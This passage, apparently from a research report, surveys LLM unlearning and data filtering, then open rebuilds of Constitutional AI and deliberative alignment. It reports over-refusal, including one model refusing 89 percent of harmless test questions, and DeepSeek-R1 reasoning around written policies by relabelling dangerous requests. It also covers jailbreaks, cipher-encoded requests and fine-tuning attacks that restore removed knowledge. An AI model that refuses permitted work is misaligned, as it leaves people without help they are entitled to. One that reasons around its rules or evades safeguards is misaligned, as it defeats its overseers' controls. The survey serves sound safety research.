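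L = (2/β) · mean of log(1 + r^β) over the forget set + α · mean of ℓ over the retain set.

ℓ is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, which keeps the model's performance there from slipping, and α sets its weight. r starts at 1 and falls towards zero as the answer becomes less probable, and so does the first term. The push on each answer is proportional to r^β / (1 + r^β), so it weakens as r falls. With β at 0.5, an answer that has become 100 times less probable gets less than a fifth of the original push, whereas gradient ascent would still push at full strength.

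SimNPO, a later variant, drops the frozen copy of the original model and uses a constant in place of the comparison with it. It also averages the model's log-probability over the tokens in an answer, so the answer's length matters less.

RMU (random misdirection for unlearning) ignores the model's answers and works on its activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. If h is the activation at a chosen layer, RMU minimises

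L = mean of ‖h_new − c·u‖² over the forget set + mean of ‖h_new − h_old‖² over the retain set.

The list u contains random numbers that stay the same throughout training, and c sets their size. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards this meaningless target, so the later layers have little information to produce an answer from. The second term keeps the activations on other text at their original values. RMU suits WMDP well because it needs only passages on the dangerous subject and passages on other subjects, not a list of questions and answers.

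### Code that worked on one benchmark

Both formulas take only a few lines of code, and code for the leading methods existed before the toolkit, but each implementation was specific to one benchmark. RMU was implemented only for WMDP. NPO had one formulation for TOFU and another for MUSE, so two papers could report "NPO" results for different formulations. UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate its own outputs with the unwanted words made less likely, did not run on any of the three benchmarks.

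The tests were scattered too. MUSE included an attack that checks whether a given text was in the training data, but TOFU didn't. Each benchmark also prepared its data separately, and switching models often meant rewriting the prompt-formatting code. Dorna and colleagues say that researchers tended to evaluate a new method on a single benchmark because adapting it to the others took too much work. These methods had reference implementations, but comparing them still took much of the work that a paper-only release would require.

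OpenUnlearning, which came out in March 2025, did for unlearning roughly what EasyEdit had done for editing. The first version of the paper describes nine methods, 16 metrics, the three benchmarks and three kinds of stress test. The published version describes 13 methods. The project also released more than 450 trained models so that other researchers could try new metrics without first training their own.

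To add a method, a contributor writes a Python class that extends a standard training program from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and registers it under a name. The class usually only has to supply the new loss function. The contributor then writes a short settings file with the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and any parameters specific to the method. A single command then runs the method on any of the benchmarks. An experiment with the smallest supplied TOFU model takes about 15 minutes and 20 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a student with one good graphics card can try several ideas in an afternoon.

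The early paper reports over 250 GitHub stars and 20,000 downloads of the trained models. By the NeurIPS conference in late 2025, Dorna and colleagues counted more than 400 stars, 100 forks and five methods contributed by others. SourcePulse's directory entry, *open-unlearning*, showed 458 stars in January 2026, about a sixth of what EasyEdit had a month later.

Stars are weak evidence of adoption, but the maintainers of both TOFU and MUSE now direct users to OpenUnlearning as the official home of their benchmarks. This is weak evidence for TOFU too, since three of its authors also worked on OpenUnlearning. It is stronger evidence for MUSE, because a separate team created that benchmark and gave up some control over how people run it. A contributor supplied the code for UNDIAL, which had not been run on any of the main benchmarks before and has since become a regular baseline.

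Researchers were still using the toolkit in 2026. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) used it to run six unlearning methods, then had a second language model write and refine prompts to elicit the forgotten answers. But the toolkit has not standardised the field. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (July 2026) still described the lack of a unified evaluation standard as an obstacle to comparing studies.

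In October 2026, another toolkit, *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), extended the first toolkit's approach to models that take both images and text. Such a model may store the same fact in more than one form, so it might stop answering written questions about a person but still identify them from a photograph, or the reverse. Open-MMUnlearning therefore tests for leakage between images and text, and for answers that return when someone alters the picture. It covers 12 methods, five of them designed for this kind of model, as well as eight models and five benchmarks on privacy, safety and copyright.

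Six of the new toolkit's seven general methods, including RMU, NPO and UNDIAL, were among the nine in the first version of OpenUnlearning. SimNPO, which came first in OpenUnlearning's comparison, is missing, although one of its inventors co-authored the new toolkit. Being included in a library seems to have mattered more than ranking well, though some methods may have been easier to adapt to images.

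### Testing the metrics

Most unlearning papers report success when some score falls. A score can fall because the model has lost the knowledge, because it still has the knowledge but no longer outputs it unprompted, or because it has become worse at everything. Dorna and colleagues tested which scores to trust by building models whose contents they knew.

OpenUnlearning trained 60 versions of a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Thirty were trained on the TOFU facts that an unlearning method would later have to remove, presented in the original wording, in paraphrase or as long biographies. The other thirty were not trained on those facts, though some were trained on decoys, such as the same questions with wrong answers. A metric's faithfulness is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen model from the first group than to one from the second. Random scoring would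 give a faithfulness of 0.5, and a perfect metric would have a faithfulness of 1.

To measure robustness, Dorna and colleagues altered about 400 unlearned models in two ways, quantization and relearning. Quantization stores the weights with less precision. This cannot add knowledge, so if a metric detects the facts only afterwards, it must have missed them before. Relearning trains the model for one pass on the forget set. A model that had lost the facts should recover them no faster than a retain model learns them. They excluded models that the metric still rated as containing the facts, and models that had lost more than a fifth of their usefulness, since nobody would release those.

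| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness to quantization | Robustness to relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Min-K membership test | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Extraction strength, the best of the 12 metrics, measures how little of an answer one has to supply before the model completes the rest. ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap, did worse because a factually wrong answer can share many words with the right one. The truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer, was the most faithful metric but among the most easily disrupted by relearning.

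The membership test is more worrying. It uses the model's confidence to guess whether a text was in the training data, and MUSE's privacy results rely on tests of this kind. These tests distinguish the two groups of models well, but rounding a model's weights can change the result, and a developer might well do that anyway to make the model cheaper to run.

Dorna and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that "no metric is truly faithful or robust". They tested one small model on one benchmark, and the best metric may be different for other models and benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on image-and-text models, BLEU, another measure of word overlap, did best of the 13 metrics. Still, before the toolkit, nobody could easily have run so many metrics on the same few hundred models.

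### A ranking that depends on the scoring

The shared code also made it possible to compare eight methods on equal terms. On TOFU, 27 attempts were made to tune each one, using the same 1-billion-weight model. The final score is the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility, so a very low score on any one of them makes the final score low. Forgetting combines the four best metrics of knowledge, privacy measures how closely the model resembles a retain model under membership tests, and utility covers other knowledge and fluent writing. Of the methods not yet introduced, IdkNLL and IdkDPO teach the model to say that it doesn't know, AltPO teaches it plausible false answers, and GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set.

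| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
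| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

SimNPO ranks first, narrowly ahead of RMU. Without the privacy score, SimNPO drops to sixth and GradDiff rises from last to first. This is because SimNPO's forgetting score of 0.32 nearly matches the retain model's 0.31, while GradDiff's 0.97 is far too high. The retain model never saw the facts, but it still gives the right answers some probability. If a model gives certain answers an abnormally low probability, an attacker can tell that somebody tried to remove them.

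SimNPO's restraint is useful for privacy, but it less clearly matters for hazardous knowledge, where a developer may not care whether people can tell that the model once knew how to make a toxin. RMU, which was designed to remove hazardous knowledge, lost points mainly on utility, and a test on fictional authors can't show which method would be better at removing dangerous biology.

Dorna and colleagues doubt their own ranking and say that choosing a proper ranking method is beyond the scope of their work. They also picked each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, because the privacy score requires a retain model that a real developer would not have. This procedure may have passed over gentler settings that would have improved the privacy scores of methods such as NPO. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of ten methods for image-and-text models, plain GradDiff tied for first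 place with MIP-Editor, a method designed for such models. An engineer who consulted both toolkits for the best method would get contradictory advice.

### Removed or hidden

Attacks have mostly shown that unlearned models still contain the knowledge. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which rephrasing the questions raised some scores on supposedly forgotten material tenfold. Further training is a stronger test. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning have consistently undone leading unlearning methods. Developers of more resistant methods often report that theirs withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples. When other researchers attack these methods, the best last only several hundred steps, and those that last longer tend to damage the model's general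 knowledge and fluency.

In August 2026, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* proposed a stricter version of the WMDP test for RMU, NPO, SimNPO and two other methods. The test runs a varied set of jailbreaks on each model and scores it by the most successful one rather than the average.

Unlearning can also be too narrow. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied an unlearning method called ReLearn to facts arranged from broad topics down to specific details, in models from six families. Forgetting mostly did not spread beyond the targeted fact. This might be ideal for deleting one person's address, but dangerous knowledge consists of many connected facts, and a model that keeps most of them may be able to work out the rest.

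Even after information is completely removed from a model, the model may still be able to look it up. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that agents can recover information through search, stored memory and other agents. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper.

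### What developers do instead

Developers of open-weight models have the most to gain from reliable unlearning, because they can't recall a model after people have downloaded it and users can switch off any separate filter that comes with it. For each of ten organisations, Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of the most downloaded model family released between January and October 2025. Six mention selecting training data for safety, from a sentence or two for Alibaba's Qwen3 to a dedicated section for IBM's Granite 3.3. None mentions tamper-resistant training, the heading under which Casper and colleagues discuss unlearning.

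Developers may still use unlearning without reporting it, and someone looking for tamper resistance might have missed a brief mention of ordinary unlearning. Some of the six reports on data describe later safety fine-tuning instead of the removal of documents before the main training. Makers of closed models can add classifiers and monitor accounts, so they may have less need for unlearning.

Filtering keeps a model from reading about a subject during training, so the model has no hidden knowledge of it for an attacker to recover. In 2025, several groups found that filtering out biological-risk material greatly reduced what models knew about it. Some filtered models withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, roughly ten times as many as the best unlearned ones. One group's filter used less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless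 documents.

Filtering seems to work for broad technical fields but not for narrow scientific topics or for habits such as rudeness. Casper and colleagues also cite OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* as a study in which one form of filtering proved ineffective for gpt-oss. In that study, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and the result still did worse than o3, one of its closed models. Even filtering that withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps may only delay an attacker by minutes and cost them tens of dollars, if they can get suitable training data. O'Brien, the review's second author, also led some of the most favourable research on filtering, so the review's comparison of filtering with unlearning isn't entirely disinterested.

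The clearest recent case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) places the release amid growing fears that autonomous AI would make hacking easier. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. The company traced this to security material in its general data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

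Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released model with a version trained without the cuts. For each task, the models got the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, a hint, and three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released model solved 81 percent. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent.

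The cuts therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. This would be a poor result if Moonshot had wanted a model that can't hack, but it only wanted to avoid advancing what freely available models could do. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash already scored 85.7 percent on the same test. The nature of hacking probably limited the effect as much as the filtering did. Finding flaws in programs draws on the same skills as writing and repairing them, so a company can't remove all the relevant material and still sell a good programming model. Moonshot also started from K3, which had already been trained on whatever security material its original data contained.

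### Evidence, cost or tooling

The availability of tools doesn't explain why developers prefer filtering data to unlearning. OpenUnlearning is free and simple to use, while filtering requires searching an enormous collection of text and perhaps retraining the model if the filter turns out to be bad. The models supplied with the toolkit are tiny compared with K3.1 Pro, which has around 3 trillion weights, and a developer at that scale would have to write its own version. But a company that can train such a model can implement NPO or RMU, whose loss functions fit on a few lines. The timing is limited evidence, since some of the models in Casper and colleagues' sample were finished before the toolkit appeared or soon afterwards.

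Computing needs also favor unlearning, since a short round of it on an existing model takes much less computation than retraining on cleaner data. But unlearning can lower a model's quality, which would give a company whose model has to compete on quality good reason to hesitate. *MUSE* tested eight methods on models with 7 billion weights and found that they often made the model worse in general and worked poorly with repeated unlearning requests or large amounts of material. Only one method avoided serious leaks of private information.

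The remaining explanation is the evidence, which fits the pattern best but not perfectly. A maker of open-weight models has to assume that somebody will try to restore the missing knowledge, and tests by outsiders suggest that this is easy after unlearning and harder after filtering. But developers were screening their data before the favourable studies of 2025. They already had staff and software for choosing training text, mostly to improve quality, so leaving out dangerous documents added little work. Convenience may therefore have played a part after all, through a company's own data pipeline instead of a public toolkit. The evidence gave developers little reason to switch to unlearning, and the developers of four of the ten model families in the 2025 sample mention neither approach.

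## Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment: papers without training code

As with data filtering, developers already have the staff and software to use methods they invent for their own models. Anthropic published one such method, Constitutional AI, in December 2022, and OpenAI published another, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. Both replace thousands of human judgements about harmful answers with a set of written rules. Neither company released its training code, so outsiders had to write their own, and most of their versions differed noticeably from the original.

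### How Constitutional AI works

Preference training usually requires people to compare tens of thousands of answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but dropped them for harmfulness. Anthropic's earlier assistant had dodged sensitive questions because the people who rated its answers rewarded evasion. Bai and colleagues wanted the new model to explain its objections instead.

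The process starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which readily answers harmful requests. In the paper's example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The experimenters ask the same model to criticise its answer, and it points out that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy. They then ask for a rewrite without the harmful content, and the new answer advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble.

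The wording of each request comes from one of 16 principles, picked at random. A revised answer has the same format as a first draft, so the cycle can be repeated. Bai and colleagues ran it four times for each of 182,831 prompts. People wrote 42,496 of these prompts, and a language model generated the rest. Because the model sometimes wrote a critique instead of a revision, the researchers also showed it worked examples of both. They then fine-tuned a fresh model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

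In the second stage, this fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model, the feedback model, answers a multiple-choice question about which one better fits a principle, such as choosing the answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. If it gives the first answer a probability of 70 percent, the training label is 0.7 rather than 1, so close calls count for less than clear ones. Bai and colleagues combined these AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness to train a preference model, which can score any answer. Reinforcement learning on about 1.3 million prompts then adjusted the fine-tuned model to produce answers with higher scores.

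Bai and colleagues also tried having the feedback model reason step by step before it chose. This pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent, and models trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Restricting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent worked better.

Crowdworkers compared the resulting models, the largest of which had 52 billion weights, with models trained entirely on human feedback. The constitutional models were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness and almost never evasive. The comparison favoured them somewhat, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one, while the human-feedback models had learned from data that rewarded evasion. Too much training also had side effects, such as models telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to hostile questions.

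Some details of the method matter little. In large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision worked almost as well. Adding principles made the revisions more varied but no less harmful. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to design constitutions, produced an effective one from only 15 of its original 58 principles. Since these details can vary, the method should be fairly easy to rebuild, at least for someone with a large enough model.

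### Anthropic's release and Hugging Face's rebuild

In a public repository, Anthropic released the principles, the worked examples, sample responses and the questions used to test whether models can recognise harm. The human-written harmful prompts were already public from earlier research. Anthropic did not release the training code or the models. Outsiders therefore knew what to ask a model, but had to generate the revisions and comparisons themselves and write their own training code.

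Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* gave a complete recipe for open models on 1 February 2024, about 14 months after Anthropic's original paper. Others may have rebuilt the method earlier without publishing their work. Hugging Face used Anthropic's principles and about 42,600 of its public prompts, but generated its own worked examples because Anthropic's had been written for a very different model. Without such examples, revisions could begin with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response", which the model would then learn to repeat. Hugging Face also wrote llm-swarm, a tool that spreads text generation across a computing cluster, because the method requires a very large number of answers.

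The largest change was in the second stage, where Hugging Face used direct preference optimization (DPO) in place of reinforcement learning. DPO trains on pairs of answers directly, so it doesn't need a preference model. For each pair, it minimises

L = log(1 + (r₋ / r₊)^β).

Here r₊ and r₋ are ratios comparing the current model with a frozen copy, like r in the unlearning method NPO, for the preferred and rejected answers respectively. β affects how far the model moves from the copy. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

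Hugging Face also made its pairs differently, using the revised answer as the preferred one and the first draft as the rejected one. This left out the central part of Anthropic's second stage, in which a model compares two answers according to a principle. The rebuild follows the first stage of Constitutional AI fairly closely, but only resembles the second.

Supervised training and DPO each used half of the prompts, or 21,300 examples. Hugging Face trained Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, on these examples and a large set of ordinary conversations, then tested it on ten harmful prompts kept out of training. The constitutional model handled all ten safely, while a baseline trained without the constitutional data handled five. When a standard jailbreak preceded the prompts, the constitutional model handled five safely and the baseline handled one.

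Ten prompts are enough to show that the recipe runs and has some effect, but too few to compare it with Anthropic's results. Hugging Face titled this part "Vibes based evaluation". The model scored the same after supervised training alone, so the test doesn't show that DPO added anything. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, the constitutional data slightly raised the supervised model's score, from about 6.25 to 6.38. Hugging Face suspected this was because the model that wrote the answers was already strong.

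Constitutional AI has a less secure place in shared frameworks than ROME has in EasyEdit. NVIDIA once had a tutorial on the method, but its web address now leads to NVIDIA's *NeMo RL Documentation*, which covers a newer library. The algorithms listed there include supervised fine-tuning, reward-model training, DPO and the common reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO, but not Constitutional AI. The omission may not inconvenience many people, because Constitutional AI is largely a way of producing training data, and anyone who has the data can run each training stage with those standard algorithms.

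### Smaller models and looser versions

Zhang (2025) brought back the AI comparisons in *Constitution or Collapse?*. Llama 3-8B answered each harmful prompt twice, and OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer according to one of Anthropic's principles. Zhang collected about 11,000 revised conversations and 6,000 comparisons, including those held back for testing, and again used DPO for the second stage. The share of harmful prompts that succeeded fell from 71 to 42 percent. The average MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46, and the model began to end some answers by repeating the same cheerful goodbye over and over.

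Zhang traced the repetition to strings of emojis in the revised answers used for training, and suggested that self-improvement may only emerge in larger models. The second claim goes further than the evidence, because Zhang proposed cleaning the emojis out of the data but did not try it, and Hugging Face had trained a model of similar size without reporting a collapse. Hugging Face had also warned that small models need worked examples, a good system prompt or some cleaning of their output. Details like these are easy to miss when every group writes its own program.

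Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested only critique and revision, without any training. They first stopped four models with 7 to 9 billion weights from refusing requests by suppressing a single direction in the models' internal activations, so that any safe answers to the 90 harmful prompts would have to come mostly from self-criticism. Revision made the answers of two Llama-based models much less harmful, and the one trained to reason did best. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to identify their answers as harmful. Some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer.

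Constitutional AI's poor results with Gemma and Qwen may be due to the experiment's preparation, because removing the models' refusals may have damaged the moral judgement that self-criticism needs. After the removal, Qwen2.5's accuracy on a test of moral judgement fell from 74 percent to 54 percent, where guessing would give about 50. Llama's score hardly changed.

The most developed open version of Constitutional AI is a variant for character training, which shapes an assistant's personality and apparent values. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) report that Anthropic uses Constitutional AI for character training but has not disclosed the full details. One of the four authors works at Anthropic. The team wrote constitutions of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including a loving assistant and a sarcastic one. A teacher model answered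 prompts with the constitution in its context, and the model being trained answered without it. The team then used DPO to train the second model to favor the teacher's answers. The trained model then generated 12,000 reflections on its own character and conversations with itself, which the team used as further training data.

The training made three open models' preferences among about 150 character traits more alike, raising their average rank correlation from 0.44 to 0.87. The models lost little or no ability on standard tests. Maiya and colleagues released their code, data and trained models, so researchers can now run this version without rebuilding anything. But it shares little with Constitutional AI beyond the use of a constitution, because it has no cycle of critique and revision and no step where an AI compares two answers under a principle.

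Everyone who used ROME's shared code ran the same procedure and hit the same error. Researchers working on Constitutional AI used the same principles and prompts but different procedures, so when Zhang's model broke down, that gave little reason to doubt Hugging Face's version and even less to doubt Anthropic's.

### How deliberative alignment works

Constitutional AI uses principles to make training examples but doesn't teach the model the principles themselves, so the model has to infer them from the examples. OpenAI considered this an inefficient way to learn and a cause of both unsafe answers and needless refusals. Deliberative alignment instead teaches the model the text of the rules.

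OpenAI starts with a reasoning model, which writes a chain of thought before its answer, and trains it to be helpful without any safety data. For each safety-related prompt, OpenAI then adds the relevant part of its safety policy to the system prompt, and the model uses this policy to reason and answer. A reward model, also given the policy, scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.

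Next, OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answers that remain. Without the policy in its prompt, the model can reproduce reasoning that refers to it only if it has learned the policy's contents. In the last stage, reinforcement learning trains the model to produce answers that the policy-aware reward model scores highly.

In OpenAI's example of how this is supposed to work, a user sends a request in a simple letter-substitution code and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The user is asking how to pay for an adult website in a way the police can't trace. The model decodes the message in its chain of thought, identifies the code as a trick, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses.

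OpenAI compared o1, which it had trained with deliberative alignment, with its own GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The benchmarks included StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to jailbreaks, and XSTest, which measures needless refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous. o1 balanced resisting jailbreaks with answering harmless questions better than the other models did. This is a good result, because training a model to refuse more attacks often makes it refuse more innocent questions. But the four models differ in far more than their safety training, so the comparison doesn't show how much deliberative alignment contributed.

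Anthropic published its principles, but OpenAI trained on internal policies, so outsiders reproducing deliberative alignment also had to write the rules their models would learn.

### Open versions of deliberative alignment

*STAR-1*, by Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025; a different group from EasyEdit's), was the first of three notable attempts. It was published in April 2025, less than four months after OpenAI's announcement. The group complained that earlier work had supplied neither concrete policies nor data, and wrote eight policies based on the public usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They gathered about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 existing sources and removed near-duplicates, which left about 41,000. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, answered each instruction using the relevant policy. GPT-4o then graded the answers for safety, sound reasoning and use of the right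 rules. Only 2,368 received full marks on all three, and the group selected 1,000 of these for variety.

In the same month, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also used DeepSeek-R1 to write reasoning for *RealSafe-R1*, but without giving it written policies. They had found that when R1 was given the policies, it sometimes reasoned around them by assigning a dangerous request to a less restricted category. They therefore chose clearly unacceptable prompts and told R1 to look for risks and refuse. A year later, Pathmanathan and Huang published the version with code described earlier, which is the closest of the three to OpenAI's method.

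| | STAR-1 | RealSafe-R1 | Pathmanathan and Huang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policies | Eight, based on public rules | None | Yes, by type of harm |
| Source of the reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Seven open reasoning models |
| Data | 1,000 examples | 15,000 examples | Examples filtered from STAR-1's 41,000 prompts |
| Reinforcement learning | No | No | Yes |
| Relation to OpenAI's method | Reproduces the supervised half | Resembles it | Reproduces both halves, with smaller models |

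Training on STAR-1 raised the safety of five reasoning models by an average of 40 percentage points across four benchmarks, while their reasoning ability fell slightly on average. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took only 45 minutes on eight graphics cards. The starting models were unusually unsafe, which makes the gain less impressive. The 7-billion-parameter model gave safe answers 45 percent of the time before training and 93 percent after, but an ordinary chat model from the same family already gave safe answers 81 percent of the time.

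Wang and colleagues also removed the reasoning from their data and trained on the answers alone. This test comes closer to isolating the effect of the reasoning than OpenAI's comparison of finished products does. Safety fell by an average of 18.5 points in the three reasoning models tested, although the loss shrank from 36 points in the smallest to 5 in the largest. In ordinary chat models, training on answers alone worked better than including the reasoning. The evidence supports deliberative alignment for reasoning models, but less clearly for large ones.

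RealSafe-R1 made models safer, but with worse side effects. On a scale from 0 to 1, the harmfulness of its 32-billion-weight model under one jailbreak method fell from 0.73 to 0.27, and reasoning scores held up well. But the 7-billion-weight version refused 89 percent of the harmless questions in XSTest, up from 8 percent before training. Even the largest version refused 19 percent, up from 5 percent. Zhang and colleagues call the increase slight, which is hard to accept for the small models. Dropping the policies may have caused the increase, since every training prompt called for a refusal and the model had no written rule about when to help.

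STAR-1 had the same problem to a lesser degree. Adding 915 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones raised the share of borderline questions that two models answered properly from 69 to 78 percent, while safety fell by about four points. STAR-1's strict filter might also have removed examples in which R1's reasoning justified getting around a policy, which would explain why written policies worked for one group and not the other.

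Pathmanathan and Huang combined seven teacher models with six students. A larger teacher did not reliably produce a safer student, and reasoning written by a very small teacher badly damaged larger students' general abilities. When a student gave an unsafe answer, it often gave safe ones on other attempts at the same prompt. The unsafe answers also left its internal state closer to that of the original, untrained student. This led to a simple repair: generate eight answers and choose the one that minimises

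s = (h_new · h_old) / (‖h_new‖ ‖h_old‖).

h_new and h_old are the internal states of the trained and original models at the end of the answer, and s measures how closely they point in the same direction. Choosing the least similar answer cut successful attacks by about 28 to 35 percent across three benchmarks, and it still helped after reinforcement learning. It also lowered scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge by about 8 and 11 percent, a larger cost than the paper's description of it as minimal suggests. In addition, the same safety classifier filtered the training data, supplied the reward and judged the final answers, so the models may partly have learned to please that classifier.

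These versions have become part of the research literature. In *SAVeR²* (November 2026), Sun, Liu and colleagues list STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 among the existing methods for making reasoning models safe. They object that such methods depend on prepared examples of safe reasoning and make too little use of the model's own ability to reason. Their alternative still begins with a short round of supervised training on prepared examples, but it relies mainly on reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for spotting malicious requests, avoiding harmful content, staying consistent and being useful. A method that OpenAI released only as a paper has thus led to a line of research, much of it built on data from researchers outside the company.

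### Why the second method was rebuilt sooner

Anthropic released more material for Constitutional AI than OpenAI did for deliberative alignment, yet the first substantial rebuild of Constitutional AI took about 14 months to appear, compared with less than four for deliberative alignment. The amount of material released therefore doesn't explain why deliberative alignment spread faster.

The difference probably has more to do with the other tools available at the time. In late 2022, few open models could follow instructions well enough to criticise their own answers. Hugging Face's rebuild relied on Mistral 7B and DPO, which both appeared in 2023. By contrast, one month after OpenAI announced deliberative alignment, DeepSeek released R1, a free model that could write the reasoning outsiders needed. RealSafe-R1 also used an existing training framework, LLaMA-Factory. Each of these tools made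 one of the safety methods easier to rebuild, although none was made for that purpose.

The months are only a rough guide because the early versions left out different parts. Hugging Face omitted the AI comparisons, and STAR-1 omitted reinforcement learning. Pathmanathan and Huang's fuller version of deliberative alignment took about 16 months, roughly as long as Hugging Face's version of Constitutional AI.

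### In-house use as evidence

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has used its own method. Maiya and colleagues describe Constitutional AI as part of how the company shapes its assistant's character. This use shows that a developer can apply the method to a large commercial model at an acceptable cost, which small experiments can't show.

A company's use of its own method in a product is weak evidence of what the method contributes. The product's safety also depends on other training, filters and monitoring, and outsiders cannot compare it with the same product trained without the method. The company may also have chosen the method partly because its staff had built it and knew how to fix it. A rival with different models and rules can't assume that it would get the same results.

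Outsiders took up the methods for different reasons. Hugging Face was attracted to Constitutional AI by its lower cost, since users only have to write principles and don't have to pay for human feedback. Wang and colleagues credited deliberative alignment with balancing safety and reasoning better than an earlier open dataset, although the results were OpenAI's own. Only Maiya and colleagues gave industrial use as a main reason for their work, noting that companies relied on character training but academics had hardly studied it. That use persuaded them more of the subject's importance than of the method's effectiveness.

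Other developers have more reason to care whether a method has worked with real users, and they have the resources to rebuild it. But their use of either method may be hard to recognise. "AI feedback" in a report could refer to Anthropic's two stages, DPO with another company's model as the judge, or something only loosely related. Similarly, safety training with written reasoning could follow OpenAI's method, STAR-1 or neither. RealSafe-R1 is a borderline case of developer uptake. Some of its authors work at the company RealAI, and they released finished models publicly, but they present the work as an initial exploration. STAR-1's data and code are easy to download but are for non-commercial research only, so a company that wanted to use them in a product would face a legal obstacle.

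### Why companies might withhold code

The debate about secrecy at AI companies is mostly about research that they don't publish. In *On closed-door AI safety research*, a participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, accused them of "safety hoarding". According to this argument, a company may keep a safety technique to itself to be known as the only safe developer, or to be ready before its rivals when regulation tightens. Safer models are also often more useful, so a company has a commercial reason not to help its competitors. A company might even hide a technique that it considers too expensive to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why its own products lack it.

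According to the same essay, most unpublished safety work probably has an innocent explanation. Preparing research for publication takes time that staff could spend on the next model, and small engineering improvements may not seem worth a paper. Some findings could also help attackers or speed up the development of more capable systems. The essay praises Anthropic for publishing Constitutional AI, so it would be unfair to call either method a clear case of hoarding. Both companies told competitors how their methods worked but kept back the materials that would have made the methods easier to use.

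Accounts of how freely AI companies publish research are mixed, and none cited here directly concerns training code. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, replied to similar concerns that most of its research on extreme risks was published, but added that colleagues might face more pressure than he did. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled resistance to publishing work that drew attention to such risks. At Anthropic, one researcher described colleagues as "generally very free to publish things" if they thought the benefit justified the effort. The essay also cites a *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for strategically important papers on generative AI.

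There may be innocent reasons for withholding the code. A company's training programs are probably tied to its own computers and other private software, so making them usable elsewhere would take considerable work. Commercial secrecy is also plausible, particularly for OpenAI, because a working version of deliberative alignment might reveal how it trained its reasoning models in general. Neither reason would have prevented OpenAI from releasing example policies or a sample of its training data, which Wang and colleagues had to replace. Anthropic has also released code for some of its later interpretability research, so it evidently has no blanket rule against releasing code.

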